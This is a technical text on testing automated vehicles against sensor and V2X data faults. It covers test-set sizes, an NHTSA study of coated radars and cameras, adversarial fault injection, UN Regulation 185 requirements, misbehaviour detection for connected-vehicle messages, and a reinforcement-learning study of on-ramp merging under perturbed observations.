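### More than a million merges

The number of possible tests grows quickly. For example, the seven forms of bad data from the first section, four sources (lidar, camera, radar and radio), five sizes, five starting times and four durations give 2,800 faults, though some are meaningless, such as a "large" loss of signal. Ten gaps, five traffic speeds, four kinds of weather and three ramps give 600 traffic scenes. Testing every fault in every scene would take 1.68 million tests.

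If a simulated merge takes 20 seconds, 1,000 computers can finish the set in a little over nine hours. Running the same set on a test track, at ten minutes a run, would take 32 years of continuous driving. Testing every pair of simultaneous faults is hard even in simulation, because there are about 3.9 million pairs and the same computers would need a year and a half to try each one in every scene.

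Engineers therefore choose which cases to run. They can leave out faults that hazard analysis shows to be irrelevant and concentrate on values near a threshold, such as true gaps of 35, 37, 44 and 46 metres. They can also use a *pairwise* design, in which every combination of two settings occurs in at least one run. The ten gaps and seven forms of bad data alone make 70 combinations, so the design needs at least 70 runs, and usually somewhat more, which is feasible on a track. But a pairwise design can easily miss the dangerous merge, which may require a nine-metre bias, a gap of about 40 metres and spray that stops the radar from contradicting the lidar, all in the same run.

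Testing only the worst faults can miss failures that milder faults cause. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that most test methods assume a car that copes with the worst faults will also cope with milder ones, and that this assumption does not generally hold for automated driving. Suppose the merging car compares its lidar with its radar and rejects the lidar when they differ by more than five metres. It detects a nine-metre bias and waits, but it doesn't detect a four-metre bias, so it accepts a true gap of 41 metres, which is shorter than its own rule allows.

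The paper also criticises the assumption that a car which completes a manoeuvre from one starting point would complete it from every point along the way. A car may handle a lidar fault at the top of the ramp by not merging. It no longer has that option if the fault begins when it is halfway across the lane marking, and only a separate test can show what it does instead.

### Body filler, tree sap and three production cars

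Stowe and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute studied how ageing and dirt affect driver-assistance sensors for NHTSA, which published the study in December 2025. The question mattered because the average vehicle on American roads was 12.1 years old in 2021. They created physical faults by placing panels in front of radars, coated with epoxy, steel-reinforced epoxy, blacktop, spruce needles, or body filler and mesh. For cameras and lidars, they used panels that were tinted, sandblasted, shellacked, coated with sealant to imitate tree sap, or covered with a film like the one that plastics give off inside a car. Most panels came in low, medium and high levels.

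The researchers first tested individual sensors on a moving vehicle, using precise satellite positioning as the reference. The coatings affected the strength of radar echoes more than the measured positions. On one radar, a medium layer of body filler weakened the average echo by about 12 decibels, to roughly a sixteenth of its original power, while a light layer of spruce needles strengthened it by about 14 decibels. The researchers caution that, for some sensors, they used the target's known position to pick out its echoes from the raw data. A car on the road doesn't have that information, so the position results may be too favourable.

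They then drove three production cars, each with a forward radar and a windscreen camera, at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a soft dummy of a stationary car. They coated the radar and left the camera clear. Vehicles 2 and 3 warned the driver and braked with all 15 coatings. Vehicle 1 neither warned nor braked in six of its 14 runs with a coated radar.

| Coating on Vehicle 1's radar | Low | Medium | High |
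|---|---|---|---|
| Epoxy | Braked | Braked | Braked |
| Blacktop | Braked | Failed | Failed |
| Steel-reinforced epoxy | Failed | Failed | Not run |
| Body filler and mesh | Braked | Braked | Failed |
| Spruce needles | Braked | Braked | Failed |

The researchers skipped the heavy layer of steel-reinforced epoxy because the lighter ones had already disabled the system. This was probably reasonable, but skipping heavier layers is risky because, as their other results show, a thicker layer can impair a sensor less than a thinner one. In one series with separate sensors, a radar tracked the target better through the thickest layer of body filler than through thinner ones, perhaps because the thickest layer suppressed all but the strongest echoes. On Vehicle 3's camera, the thickest coat of shellac caused fewer lane-detection errors than the thinner coats, which contained more air bubbles.

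The lane tests also show why a fault-free run is useful. With no coating in front of its camera, Vehicle 1 still failed to detect the dashed yellow line on its left about 60% of the time. Without that baseline, a reader would have blamed the coatings for most of the missed detections in the coated runs.

When the researchers covered Vehicle 1's radar with the heaviest steel-reinforced epoxy and repeated the braking test, the car reported an error and switched off its radar functions after about three runs, or 15 minutes. Vehicle 3 issued warnings during the tests but still braked. Vehicle 2 issued no warnings. That could be a good sign, because its camera and radar together were evidently enough to recognise the dummy. But if the radar was contributing little, the owner was driving with reduced backup without knowing it, which resembles a latent fault in hardware analysis.

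### Which results carry over to a car without a driver

Tests of separate sensors did not predict how the cars would behave, which is the most transferable finding. A coating that barely changed the measured positions could disable emergency braking in one car and make no difference in another. Stowe and colleagues suggest that Vehicle 1 may have relied more on echo strength to recognise objects. The maker of the merging car therefore has to supplement its radar supplier's test results by testing the radar in the finished car, behind the actual bumper and behind one that a body shop has repaired with filler.

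The 15-minute delay would be unacceptable without a driver. In the earlier example, the engineers gave the merging car 0.3 seconds to detect a fault, and 15 minutes is 3,000 times as long. Several manufacturers told the researchers that drivers remain responsible for driver-assistance systems, so a system that detects degraded performance can switch itself off. The merging car can't do this because it has no driver to take over.

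Much of the rest generalizes less well. The cars approached at low speed on the advice of the institute's safety committee, whereas test standards for emergency braking go up to 50 mph, where a car needs four times the braking distance. The scene contained one target and little else, and none of the production cars had lidar. A coating mostly hides objects or weakens their echoes, so the results are evidence about missed objects and reveal little about a sensor that detects every object clearly but places it nine metres too far away.

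The number of tests was also small. Vehicle 2 passed all 15, but that would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, even if the coatings were a random sample of those that cars pick up in use. The adaptive cruise control worked in every test on all three cars. The researchers attribute this to its use of both camera and radar and to the longer time it has to track a vehicle ahead. A merging car has less time to detect traffic approaching from behind at a closing speed of 10 metres per second.

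### Faults drawn at random and faults chosen to do harm

Testers using a simulator can inject faults at random or have a program search for the most damaging ones, an approach called *adversarial*. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried both on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Their adversarial search found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none.

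The first figure does not show that the software was dangerous, nor does the second show that it was safe. Random injection estimates how often, on average, the car comes to harm if faults and traffic occur in the proportions the tester chose. Adversarial injection looks for a worst case. It can prove that a dangerous fault exists but cannot show how often it will occur on the road, and the 561 harmful faults found by a search could all be variants of one rare merge. The search may also produce faults that no real lidar could, such as a distance that jumps by 50 metres for exactly one reading. If it finds nothing, the car may be safe or the search program may be weak.

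Neither method can produce a real-world risk by itself, because the experimenter causes the fault. The harm per hour from all faults is

R = f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + … + fₖhₖ,

where fᵢ is how often fault i occurs per hour of driving and hᵢ is the probability that it leads to harm in real traffic. Fault injection can estimate only hᵢ. The frequencies have to come from hardware failure rates or from cars in use.

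The two approaches work better together. A search first finds the dangerous region, such as true gaps of 36 to 45 metres. The tester then uses *importance sampling*, which means sampling that region heavily and correcting for this by weighting each run by p/q, where p is the probability of the situation in reality and q is its probability in the test.

Suppose such gaps make up 4.5% of real merges but half of 1,000 simulated ones, so each run in the region has a weight of 0.045/0.5 = 0.09. If 400 of those 500 merges go wrong, the estimated probability that the bias makes a merge go wrong is 400 × 0.09/1,000 = 3.6%. Random sampling would have given the tester only about 45 runs in the dangerous region. But the estimate depends on p being accurate. If the gaps are really twice as common as assumed, the bad merges are too, and more simulation won't reveal the mistake.

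The worst case matters more than the average when an attacker chooses when a fault occurs. If a circuit fails at random, the average determines how many people get hurt, and the worst case mainly helps engineers decide what to fix.

### What the UN rules require of a test

UN News reports that the new UN rules require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. A June 2026 proposal to change the global technical regulation (GTR), listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

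A simulator's stated limitations are especially useful for sensor faults. In a simulator that treats body filler as a uniform layer that weakens every radar echo, thicker filler would always make detection worse, but Stowe and colleagues saw the opposite in one series of tests. A manufacturer using such a simulator would have to declare that it isn't valid for damaged or repaired bumpers and test those on a track. The University of York advises that engineers must validate a simulation's fidelity before using it to justify less real-world testing. It also considers simulation better suited to known triggering conditions than to unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

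To validate the simulation of the merging car, testers could inject the same nine-metre bias in the simulator and on the track and compare the detection times. If the car takes 0.1 seconds to detect the bias in the simulator and 0.4 seconds on the track, the simulated sensors may be less noisy than real ones, which makes a disagreement between them too easy to detect. The simulation would then wrongly indicate that the car meets its 0.3-second limit.

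UN rules for other vehicle systems may soon borrow the provisions on virtual testing, and a workshop in May 2026 discussed how. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, participants still needed to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels, among other points.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* goes through the test provisions of UN Regulation No. 185 paragraph by paragraph. Under these provisions, the manufacturer must explain in its safety case how it selected its scenarios, and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" by which it judges whether they cover the ODD. Assessors then check whether virtual, track and real-world tests together provide enough coverage to support the manufacturer's claims. Foretellix, which sells software that measures coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence, but none of the provisions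 it quotes rules them out. Total mileage is weak evidence of how a car handles rare sensor faults, but it can still help show how often ordinary merges go wrong.

The regulation leaves the choice of coverage metric to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 under which coverage can refer to the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. According to a footnote, no single item is enough. The list has no separate item for types of sensor fault, so a manufacturer could report high coverage of roads, weather and manoeuvres when the only fault it tested was a disconnected lidar. An assessor who wants to know about biased, frozen or delayed data will have to ask for a breakdown by fault type.

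The assessor can also run *confirmatory tests* to check the manufacturer's claims. Under another Commission proposal from April, the assessor may choose scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and may run virtual tests within the toolchain's capabilities. Track tests are not automatic, and the June change to the GTR clarified that the detailed provisions for confirmatory track tests apply when such tests are conducted or required.

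Under an August 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer repeats a confirmatory test that goes badly. If the results agree, the manufacturer develops a remedy, and if they differ, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. The summary doesn't specify a number of repetitions. One is enough for a fault that has the same effect every time, but it can miss an intermittent fault. If a loose connector spoiled one merge in five, a single repeat would have an 80% chance of a good result, and the manufacturer would need 14 repetitions to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem again.

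### How many fallback tests are sufficient?

Paragraph 7.3.2.14 of No. 185 covers the selection of scenarios, including those in which the car has to start a fallback. On 30 April 2026, the European Commission proposed new guidance on what "sufficient" means for this paragraph. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the word refers to the scope of the fallback tests. The guidance encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total number, but the Commission removed references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for assessing sample size.

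A set of tests can cover a wide range of conditions and still be too small. Suppose a manufacturer tests 20 fallbacks, each with a different sensor fault or in different traffic, and all 20 succeed. A car that mishandles one fallback in ten would pass all 20 tests about 12% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence, the results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The manufacturer could justify its choice of each scenario without anyone doing this calculation.

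The change can reasonably be defended, because statistical formulas assume that the tests are a random sample, and engineers pick fallback scenarios deliberately. A formula applied to 20 hand-picked scenarios would give a precise-looking figure for the wrong quantity. On the same day, the Commission also proposed guidance on another paragraph, 8.3.2.4.1.4, that encourages manufacturers to provide calculations explaining how many people took part in their tests, so it didn't abandon statistics in general.

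The objection applies to sampling across scenarios, though. The 3/n rule works well for repeating one kind of fault under varied conditions, and an assessor can still ask for the number of runs and failures for each fault. At 20 seconds a run, one computer could simulate 300 varied merges with a nine-metre lidar bias in 100 minutes. The same runs on a track would take about 50 hours, which is a lot for every fault on the list but reasonable for the few that the simulator can't reproduce.

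## Evidence on faulty data received from other vehicles and the roadside

A tester can inject faults into the merging car's own lidar, but not into every car that might send it a message. In one version of the merge, a barrier blocks the merging car's view, so it relies on a position that the other car sends by radio. It uses this position as it would a lidar reading. The merging car can check its own lidar against a reflector in the housing, examine the raw echoes and stop using the sensor after a failed self-test, but it receives only the calculated position from the other car. The satellite receiver, clock and software that produced that position belong to someone else and may not have been serviced for years.

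### What the messages contain

A *cooperative awareness message* (CAM) contains the time and the sending vehicle's position, motion, dimensions and type. It goes to everyone within direct radio range, and receivers must not forward it. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, updated its CAM standard in May 2026. The American equivalent of the CAM is the *basic safety message*.

A vehicle sends a new CAM when it has moved more than 4 metres, turned more than 4 degrees or changed speed by more than 0.5 m/s since the last one. The interval must be between 0.1 seconds and one second. A car at 30 m/s that checks these conditions every 0.1 seconds therefore sends a CAM every 0.2 seconds, or every six metres. If the radio channel is crowded, the interval can grow to one second, in which the car covers 30 metres.

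A *collective perception message* (CPM) lists the objects a vehicle or roadside unit has detected with its sensors, including cars and pedestrians without radios. According to ETSI (2023), the entry for each object should include at least a position and the time of detection. The sender can add the types of its sensors, their fields of view and the areas of road it found empty. CPMs from a camera on a gantry above the motorway could give the merging car the positions of all the traffic behind the barrier.

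Senders also estimate the quality of their data. The *confidence value* is the estimated accuracy of a measurement, generally at the 95% level. A position with a confidence value of two metres should be within two metres of the true position 95 times out of 100. *Object perception quality* expresses how likely a reported object is to exist.

These estimates help a receiver give more weight to better data, but the sender normally calculates them assuming that its equipment works. A car whose satellite receiver has an undetected nine-metre bias may still send a confidence value of two metres. The merging car would then give this position more weight than a correct one with a confidence value of four metres.

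### How a message goes wrong

Suppose a message places the other car 45 metres behind the merging car's present position, but the measurement is 300 milliseconds old. At 30 m/s, the other car has since travelled 30 × 0.3 = 9 metres, so it is now 36 metres behind that position. The error is again nine metres, even though every sensor in both cars is accurate.

If the time stamp is right, the 0.3-second delay is nearly harmless, because the merging car can move the other car forward by nine metres in its world model. Even if the other car has been accelerating at 2 m/s², the corrected position is off by only ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 0.09 metres. But if the sender's clock is 0.3 seconds fast, the old measurement looks new and the merging car makes no correction. If the clock is 0.3 seconds slow, the merging car corrects twice as much as it should and places the other car nine metres too close. This may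 make it miss a usable gap but won't cause it to merge into one that is too short.

Lost messages also make the data older. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second sends a CAM every 0.2 seconds and three in a row are lost, its last received position is 0.8 seconds old just before the next CAM arrives, and the car has moved 24 metres. If each message had a 20% chance of being lost and losses were independent, the chance of losing three in a row would be 0.8%. Losses usually aren't independent, because a lorry that blocks one message will probably block the next. Collective perception can make losses more common. Todisco, Andreani and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* that collective perception may significantly increase the load on the radio channel, and they recommend designing message generation and radio access together.

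A position can also be wrong before the sender transmits it. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) explains that satellite signals that bounce off structures arrive late and degrade the calculated position. The paper also demonstrates an attack in which false satellite signals make roadside and vehicle equipment exchange wrong data. The attacker does this without altering the message, because the victim's equipment calculates the false position, signs it and sends it.

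With CPMs, a vehicle can pass on an error about a third vehicle. Suppose a car on the main road sees the narrow city car, misjudges its distance by nine metres and includes it in a CPM. The merging car then receives a properly formatted message containing the wrong distance, even though the sender has no fault. CPMs give positions relative to the sender, so the receiver must add the sender's satellite position. If that is wrong, every object in the list shifts by the same amount. A roadside camera at a surveyed location avoids the satellite error, but all the positions it reports can still shift if a lorry knocks its mast.

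Three CPMs that agree may not be independent observations. Each sender may have combined its own sensor data with messages from others, so all three reports could come from one bad measurement.

### More messages, more cars that aren't there

In *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026) simulated such errors without any attacker. They ran more than 1,000 ten-second simulations of a five-kilometre, four-lane motorway with 60 vehicles per kilometre, half of which sent CPMs every 0.1 seconds. They added sensor noise, lost messages and satellite errors one after another. A vehicle counted as known if the receiving car placed it within five metres of its true position.

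With error-free messages, the receiving car had information on about 98% of the other vehicles. Very noisy sensors reduced this to about 75%. Lost messages had little effect at short range, because several cars usually reported the same vehicle. Satellite positioning errors reduced the share by only about three percentage points, but they created ghost vehicles. The software has to determine which reports describe the same vehicle before combining them, and if two reported positions for one car are too far apart, it may list the car twice. Satellite positioning errors added one ghost on average, and noisy sensors raised the number to about four.

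The noisy case is quite pessimistic, since its position errors have a standard deviation of five metres at a distance of 100 metres. But in *Fusion or Confusion?*, a companion study with Toyota engineers, Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025) found ghosts even with low noise and small satellite errors. One cause was a seemingly reasonable rule that two reports from the same sender can't describe the same object. The position errors of correctly identified vehicles also grew as more cars sent messages.

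Under the five-metre criterion, the nine-metre error in the merge would count as both a missed car and a ghost. The merging car's decision depends on whether the real car is also on the list. The merging car waits if the list contains the real car at 36 metres and a ghost at 45, but merges if the list contains only a car at 45.

### What a signature proves

V2X messages carry digital signatures. In the American system, the format comes from IEEE 1609.2, which ETSI's security documents also use. A valid signature proves that the message came from the holder of a valid certificate and that nobody altered it in transit, but not that the position it reports is true. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) explains that a receiver has to compare a satellite position with physical reality to detect that it has been falsified.

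ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) calls sending false or misleading information *misbehaviour*, whether or not it is deliberate. A car with a broken satellite receiver is therefore a "misbehaving entity", just as a car under an attacker's control is. This is sensible because the recipient of the messages can't tell the two apart and has to protect itself against both.

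ETSI sorts the checks a receiver can make into five classes. The table applies them to a message that places the other car nine metres too far back in its lane.

| What the receiver compares the message with | Example | Would it expose the nine-metre error? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible limits | Speed too high for the type of vehicle | No |
| Earlier messages from the same sender | Change of position doesn't match the speed | Only if the error starts suddenly |
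| Map and surroundings | Position isn't on a road | No, because the false position is in the same lane |
| The receiver's own sensors | Lidar or radar finds the car somewhere else | Yes, if the receiver can see the car |
| Messages from other senders | Two vehicles claim the same place | Only if another vehicle is there or reports the car's true position |

Whether the second check catches an error depends on how quickly the error grows. If a nine-metre offset appears between two messages sent 0.2 seconds apart, the other car seems to move three metres backwards instead of six metres forwards, which is easy to detect. If the offset grows by 0.1 metres per second, it takes 90 seconds to reach nine metres, and the change in position between messages almost exactly matches the reported speed.

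That leaves the receiver's own sensors as the best check in most cases, but the merging car needs the message because its sensors can't see past the barrier. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* proposes that a car with obstructed sensors should escalate every message containing a position to a closer examination. This is cautious, but the car would raise the most false alarms where it most needs the messages.

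ETSI's standards for CAMs and CPMs make it optional for a car to check the information it receives before using it.

### Reporting a bad sender

A car that detects misbehaviour can send a report to a central *misbehaviour authority*. The report contains the suspicious message and the checks it failed, so the authority can repeat them. The authority may then revoke the certificate of the suspicious message's sender. In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies a report format, and ETSI's standard incorporates a module from it for reports on basic safety messages.

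Reporting protects future receivers, but not the car that is about to merge. ETSI notes that reporting does not happen in real time. The car may send its report hours later through a charging station, a home Wi-Fi network or a garage's diagnostic equipment, and it doesn't wait for a decision. ETSI lets the manufacturer decide when to report and excludes the car's immediate reaction from the reporting standard's scope. A manufacturer can therefore comply with the standard without showing that its car ever ignores a bad message.

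Revocation would also be too severe a response to a minor fault such as a loose antenna. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), a white paper from an association of carmakers and telecommunications companies, proposes matching the remedy to the severity of the misbehaviour, with software updates among the options. Trust schemes can also penalise vehicles that report truthfully. *SAFE* (2026) measures how often this happens because messages are lost or evaluations happen at the wrong moment, using a simulated network in which every vehicle is truthful.

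### How well do detectors work?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) compares two detectors on VeReMi, a public set of simulated safety messages with labels identifying the false ones. The first learns from rewards and penalties (reinforcement learning) and follows messages over time. The second, XGBoost, combines many decision trees and judges each short series of messages separately.

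The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of false messages that the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 1. They also deleted up to 20% of the values to imitate faults and radio gaps.

| False data | Reinforcement learning, complete data | Same, 20% missing at random | XGBoost, complete data | Same, 20% missing at random |
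|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same position sent repeatedly | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| True position plus a constant offset | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| True data sent late | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

With complete data, delay was the hardest of these for both detectors to catch, probably because the values in a late message were all correct at the same earlier moment and so agree with one another. The reinforcement-learning detector looks clearly better in the table, but it was easier to fool when an attacker filled gaps in the data with carefully chosen values. The attack succeeded in 58% to 78% of attempts against it and in at most 35% against XGBoost. Sedar and Kalalas tested this attack only on messages with random speeds, but an engineer who chose a detector from the table alone could still pick the one that is easier to attack.

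The scores also can't be applied directly to real traffic, because they imply that about a fifth or more of the test data was false. Suppose that on the road one message in 10,000 is false, and that a detector catches 98% of the false messages but also flags 1% of the true ones. Out of a million messages, it would flag 98 false ones and 9,999 true ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be wrong. A car that stopped relying on its radio after each alarm would hardly ever use it. The size of the error also matters, since an offset of 100 metres is much easier to detect than one of nine metres.

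A detection score also does not measure how the car reacts. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) criticises earlier work for concentrating on detection and reporting rather than vehicle movement, though it cites a few studies that include the vehicle's reaction. If the merging car's detector needs ten messages sent 0.2 seconds apart, it takes about two seconds to raise an alarm, and by then the car may have crossed the lane marking. The fault-injection tests from the previous section can measure the car's reaction if the tester alters the incoming messages and records how the merge ends.

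### Losing the link

A car with cooperative cruise control loses early warning of braking ahead when it falls back on its own sensors. Ordinary adaptive cruise control uses radar or a camera to keep its distance from the car ahead. The cooperative version also receives the acceleration of the car ahead by radio, so the following car can start to brake before its radar has measured a change in the gap.

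If both cars travel at speed v and brake equally hard, the following car needs a gap of at least v × t, where t is how much later it starts to brake. Suppose t is 0.3 seconds with the radio and 0.9 seconds without it. At 30 m/s, the minimum gap is 9 metres with the radio and 27 metres without it, before any safety margin.

When the link fails, the following car has to open the gap by 18 metres, which takes nine seconds if it drives 2 m/s slower than the leading car. If the leading car brakes at 6 m/s² at the start of that period, the following car hits it about two seconds later at a relative speed of 5.4 m/s (19 km/h). Switching to a safe mode after losing the link is not enough if the car was already too close for that mode. The manufacturer has to choose a longer gap from the beginning, make the following car brake as soon as messages stop, or show that link failure and hard braking rarely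 coincide. This is difficult to show if the two have a common cause, such as a crash ahead that makes everyone brake and fills the radio channel with warnings.

The car also has to detect when the link has failed. Because a CAM sender may wait up to a second between messages, a short silence can be normal. A cruise control system that relied on CAMs alone could lose a second before detecting a failure, more than the 0.9 seconds in the example, so it needs more frequent messages or a stricter time limit.

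In Mohammadisarab and colleagues' simulation, a car without any messages was aware of only about 71% of the vehicles within 50 metres, because other vehicles blocked its sensors' view. With error-free messages, it was aware of 98%. With very noisy sensors, the share was about 50% without messages and 75% with them. Even poor messages therefore helped the car find real vehicles, and a car that switches off its radio whenever the data get worse may become less safe. These figures are for an immediate loss of all messages on a straight motorway and don't show how a car should drive afterwards.

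The merging car on the ramp must not assume the road is empty because it receives no messages, since the approaching car may have a broken radio or none at all. If the messages stop, the merging car has to slow down until its own sensors can see past the barrier, which is possible only if enough ramp remains.

A stricter design would let messages make the car more cautious but never less. A message could stop a merge that the car's own sensors would allow, but could not permit one that they can't confirm is safe. The nine-metre error would then be harmless, because the car would measure the gap itself before merging. However, ghost vehicles could keep the car waiting, and the car would gain little from the radio when a barrier blocks its sensors' view. The rule is easier to enforce in a hand-written planner than in a learned policy, which may use messages in any way that its training rewarded.

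### What the approval rules cover

UN Regulation No. 155, a cybersecurity regulation that came into force in 2021, requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing cyber risks and to assess those risks for each vehicle type. It lists forged V2X messages as a threat, and the countermeasure it prescribes is to verify that a message is authentic and unaltered. A correctly signed message would pass this check even if the sending car's satellite receiver were broken and the position in the message were wrong.

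The new UN rules on automated driving don't close this gap. In May 2026, the drafting group listed connectivity among the subjects that the original versions did not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs. No. 185 still applies to a connected car, and its broad definition of failure probably covers a lost radio link if the car needs the link to drive within its ODD. It is less clear whether the definition covers false messages. Like the narrow city car, they can cause a dangerous merge when nothing in the merging car is faulty. The car that sent the wrong position may come from another manufacturer, which has no part in the merging car's approval.

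The group has since made connectivity a work item for its second phase. It falls under the requirements for the driving task, alongside remote assistance and mitigated risk conditions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the terms of reference proposed in September 2026 give the group until January 2029 to deliver its drafts, which must be performance-based and technology-neutral. UN requirements on data from other vehicles are therefore unlikely to apply before 2029.

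The United States has not filled the gap either. In July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on topics for new voluntary guidance on automated driving, but none of the potential chapters specifically covers connectivity. The comment period runs until the end of July 2027. For now, an authority that wants to know how a car handles a false position in a signed message must ask for that evidence under the general requirements for the safety case.

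## Experiments on learned multi-agent driving policies with faulty observations

So far, the merging car has followed an engineer's rule to accept any gap of 1.5 seconds or more. Anyone can calculate from this rule that a nine-metre error is dangerous only when the true gap is between 36 and 45 metres. But some researchers let a group of connected vehicles learn to merge by trial and error in a simulator. This produces a neural network with thousands of parameters, and nobody can tell which sensor errors are dangerous by reading them. The evidence has to come from experiments, or from a separate program that checks the network's choices.

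### Learning to merge as a group

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning* (MARL) does this for several decision-makers whose actions affect one another. The learned rule for choosing actions is called a *policy*.

In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained four simulated vehicles to merge where a ramp joins a single-lane main road. The *state* is the complete description of the traffic at one moment. Each vehicle receives only a partial *observation* of it, which covers itself and up to four neighbours, the nearest vehicles ahead and behind on each road. An observation has 20 numbers, four for each of the five vehicles: whether it exists, its position along the road, its speed and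 its lane. Each vehicle's *action* is an acceleration.

At each time step, the reward is

r = −1 + r(goal) + r(speed) + r(collision).

The −1 term penalises taking time. Without it, the vehicles might learn that the safest way to merge is to wait indefinitely. The goal term is a bonus that shrinks the longer the merge takes, the speed term rewards a suitable speed, and the collision term is a penalty. The vehicles share the task, because a run succeeds only if all four get past the merge. Training maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

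During training, each vehicle has two networks, an *actor* and a *critic*. The actor is the policy network, which chooses the vehicle's actions from that vehicle's observation alone. The critic receives the observations and actions of all four vehicles and estimates future reward, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Giving the critic this wider view helps because it is hard to tell from one vehicle's observation whether a merge failed because of that vehicle's action or a neighbour's. After training, the vehicles drive without the critics, so each acts only on its own observation.

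### How one wrong position spreads

Suppose vehicle 1 misreads the position of vehicle 2 and slows down to let it through, when with correct data all the vehicles would have kept their speeds. Vehicle 3 observes everything correctly, but it learned to merge among vehicles that don't slow down in this situation, so its reaction is hard to predict. Shi and colleagues point out that whatever vehicle 3 does next, either safety or traffic flow may suffer.

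In one simulated run, vehicle 4 receives a false observation at step 9 that makes vehicle 2 appear farther back and slower than it is. Vehicle 4 brakes to avoid a collision that was not going to happen, and vehicles 1 and 3 then brake too. Vehicle 3 doesn't pass the merging point until step 15, far behind vehicle 2. In another run, the observation is wrong in the opposite direction, so vehicle 4 overestimates its distance from vehicle 2, doesn't slow down, and collides with it at step 11.

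The chain of braking shows why fault detectors have difficulty stopping errors. A detector in vehicle 1 or vehicle 3 would have found nothing wrong, because vehicle 4 really was braking. Once a vehicle has acted on a false position, the error no longer appears in any vehicle's data. The vehicle that received the false observation is therefore the only one that can detect the error, and it must do so before it reacts.

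Errors can also spread through radio messages. If a car broadcasts a false position, every vehicle in range receives it at the same time, and several may react in conflicting ways. Shi and colleagues' experiment does not cover this, since only one vehicle at a time misreads one neighbour.

### A limited error and an opponent that chooses it

Let o be the true observation of a neighbour and b the error that a fault adds to it. The vehicle then receives

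ô = o + clip(b, −ε, ε),

where "clip" cuts off anything outside the range from −ε to ε. No position or speed can be wrong by more than ε, the *perturbation budget*. With a budget of ten metres, the car that is really 36 metres behind the merging car could appear anywhere between 26 and 46 metres back. Shi and colleagues justify the limit by arguing that larger errors would be easy to detect.

They give no value for ε, but their results imply a minimum for position. The position errors in their detection tests have a mean size of 9.10 metres and a root mean square of 9.31 metres. A root mean square can't exceed the largest value, so the limit on position error was at least 9.31 metres. The two averages are so close that most of the errors must have been about nine metres, like the one in the merging car.

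The simplest way to prepare the vehicles is to draw b at random during training. Shi and colleagues argue that most random errors are too harmless to teach the vehicles much, so they trained an opponent. This *fault generator* is another neural network, which receives all four vehicles' true observations and chooses b. Its reward is

r′ = −(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄),

so it gains whatever the vehicles lose. The generator and the vehicles train at the same time. As the vehicles learn to cope with one kind of error, the generator looks for another. It can't choose which vehicle receives the false data or which neighbour the data describe, because the simulator picks both at random. That makes it a weaker opponent than a real attacker, who can choose the victim and the moment.

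The vehicles also have a fault detector, a *gated recurrent unit*, which is a network with a memory that it updates at every step. The memory allows it to detect that a neighbour has jumped forward nine metres since the last observation. An ordinary feedforward network can't do this because it treats each observation separately. From the history of observations, the detector estimates the probability that each neighbour's data are faulty and what the true values are. The policy network receives these estimates along with the raw observation. The detector learns by comparison with the true positions, which a simulator always has. A manufacturer training one on road data would need reference measurements of the surrounding traffic.

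### How well the vehicles coped

Averaged over the training runs, a standard policy trained and tested without faults had collisions in 11.3% of its merges. When the same method was trained and tested with the generator's faults, the collision rate rose to 22.9%. Giving the critics the true observations during training reduced the rate to 15.1%, and adding the detector reduced it to 12.5%. About three-quarters of the improvement came from the change in training and the rest from the detector.

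The 12.5% and the fault-free 11.3% come from different policies, though Shi and colleagues describe performance with faults as comparable to performance without them. Comparing one policy with and without faults is more informative, and this is possible for the best of each method's six training runs. All three policies in the table trained against a generator.

| Collisions in testing | Full method | Without the detector | Standard method |
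|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 2.4% | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| Random faults | 10.4% | 19.0% | 19.6% |
| Faults from a generator retrained against the finished policy | 10.1% | 15.2% | 21.6% |

The full method was the safest in every row, but faults made its collisions about four times as frequent, so it's hard to call it insensitive to them. The difference between 10.4% and 10.1% is probably noise, because with 1,000 merges per condition, chance alone would easily shift such a rate by a percentage point.

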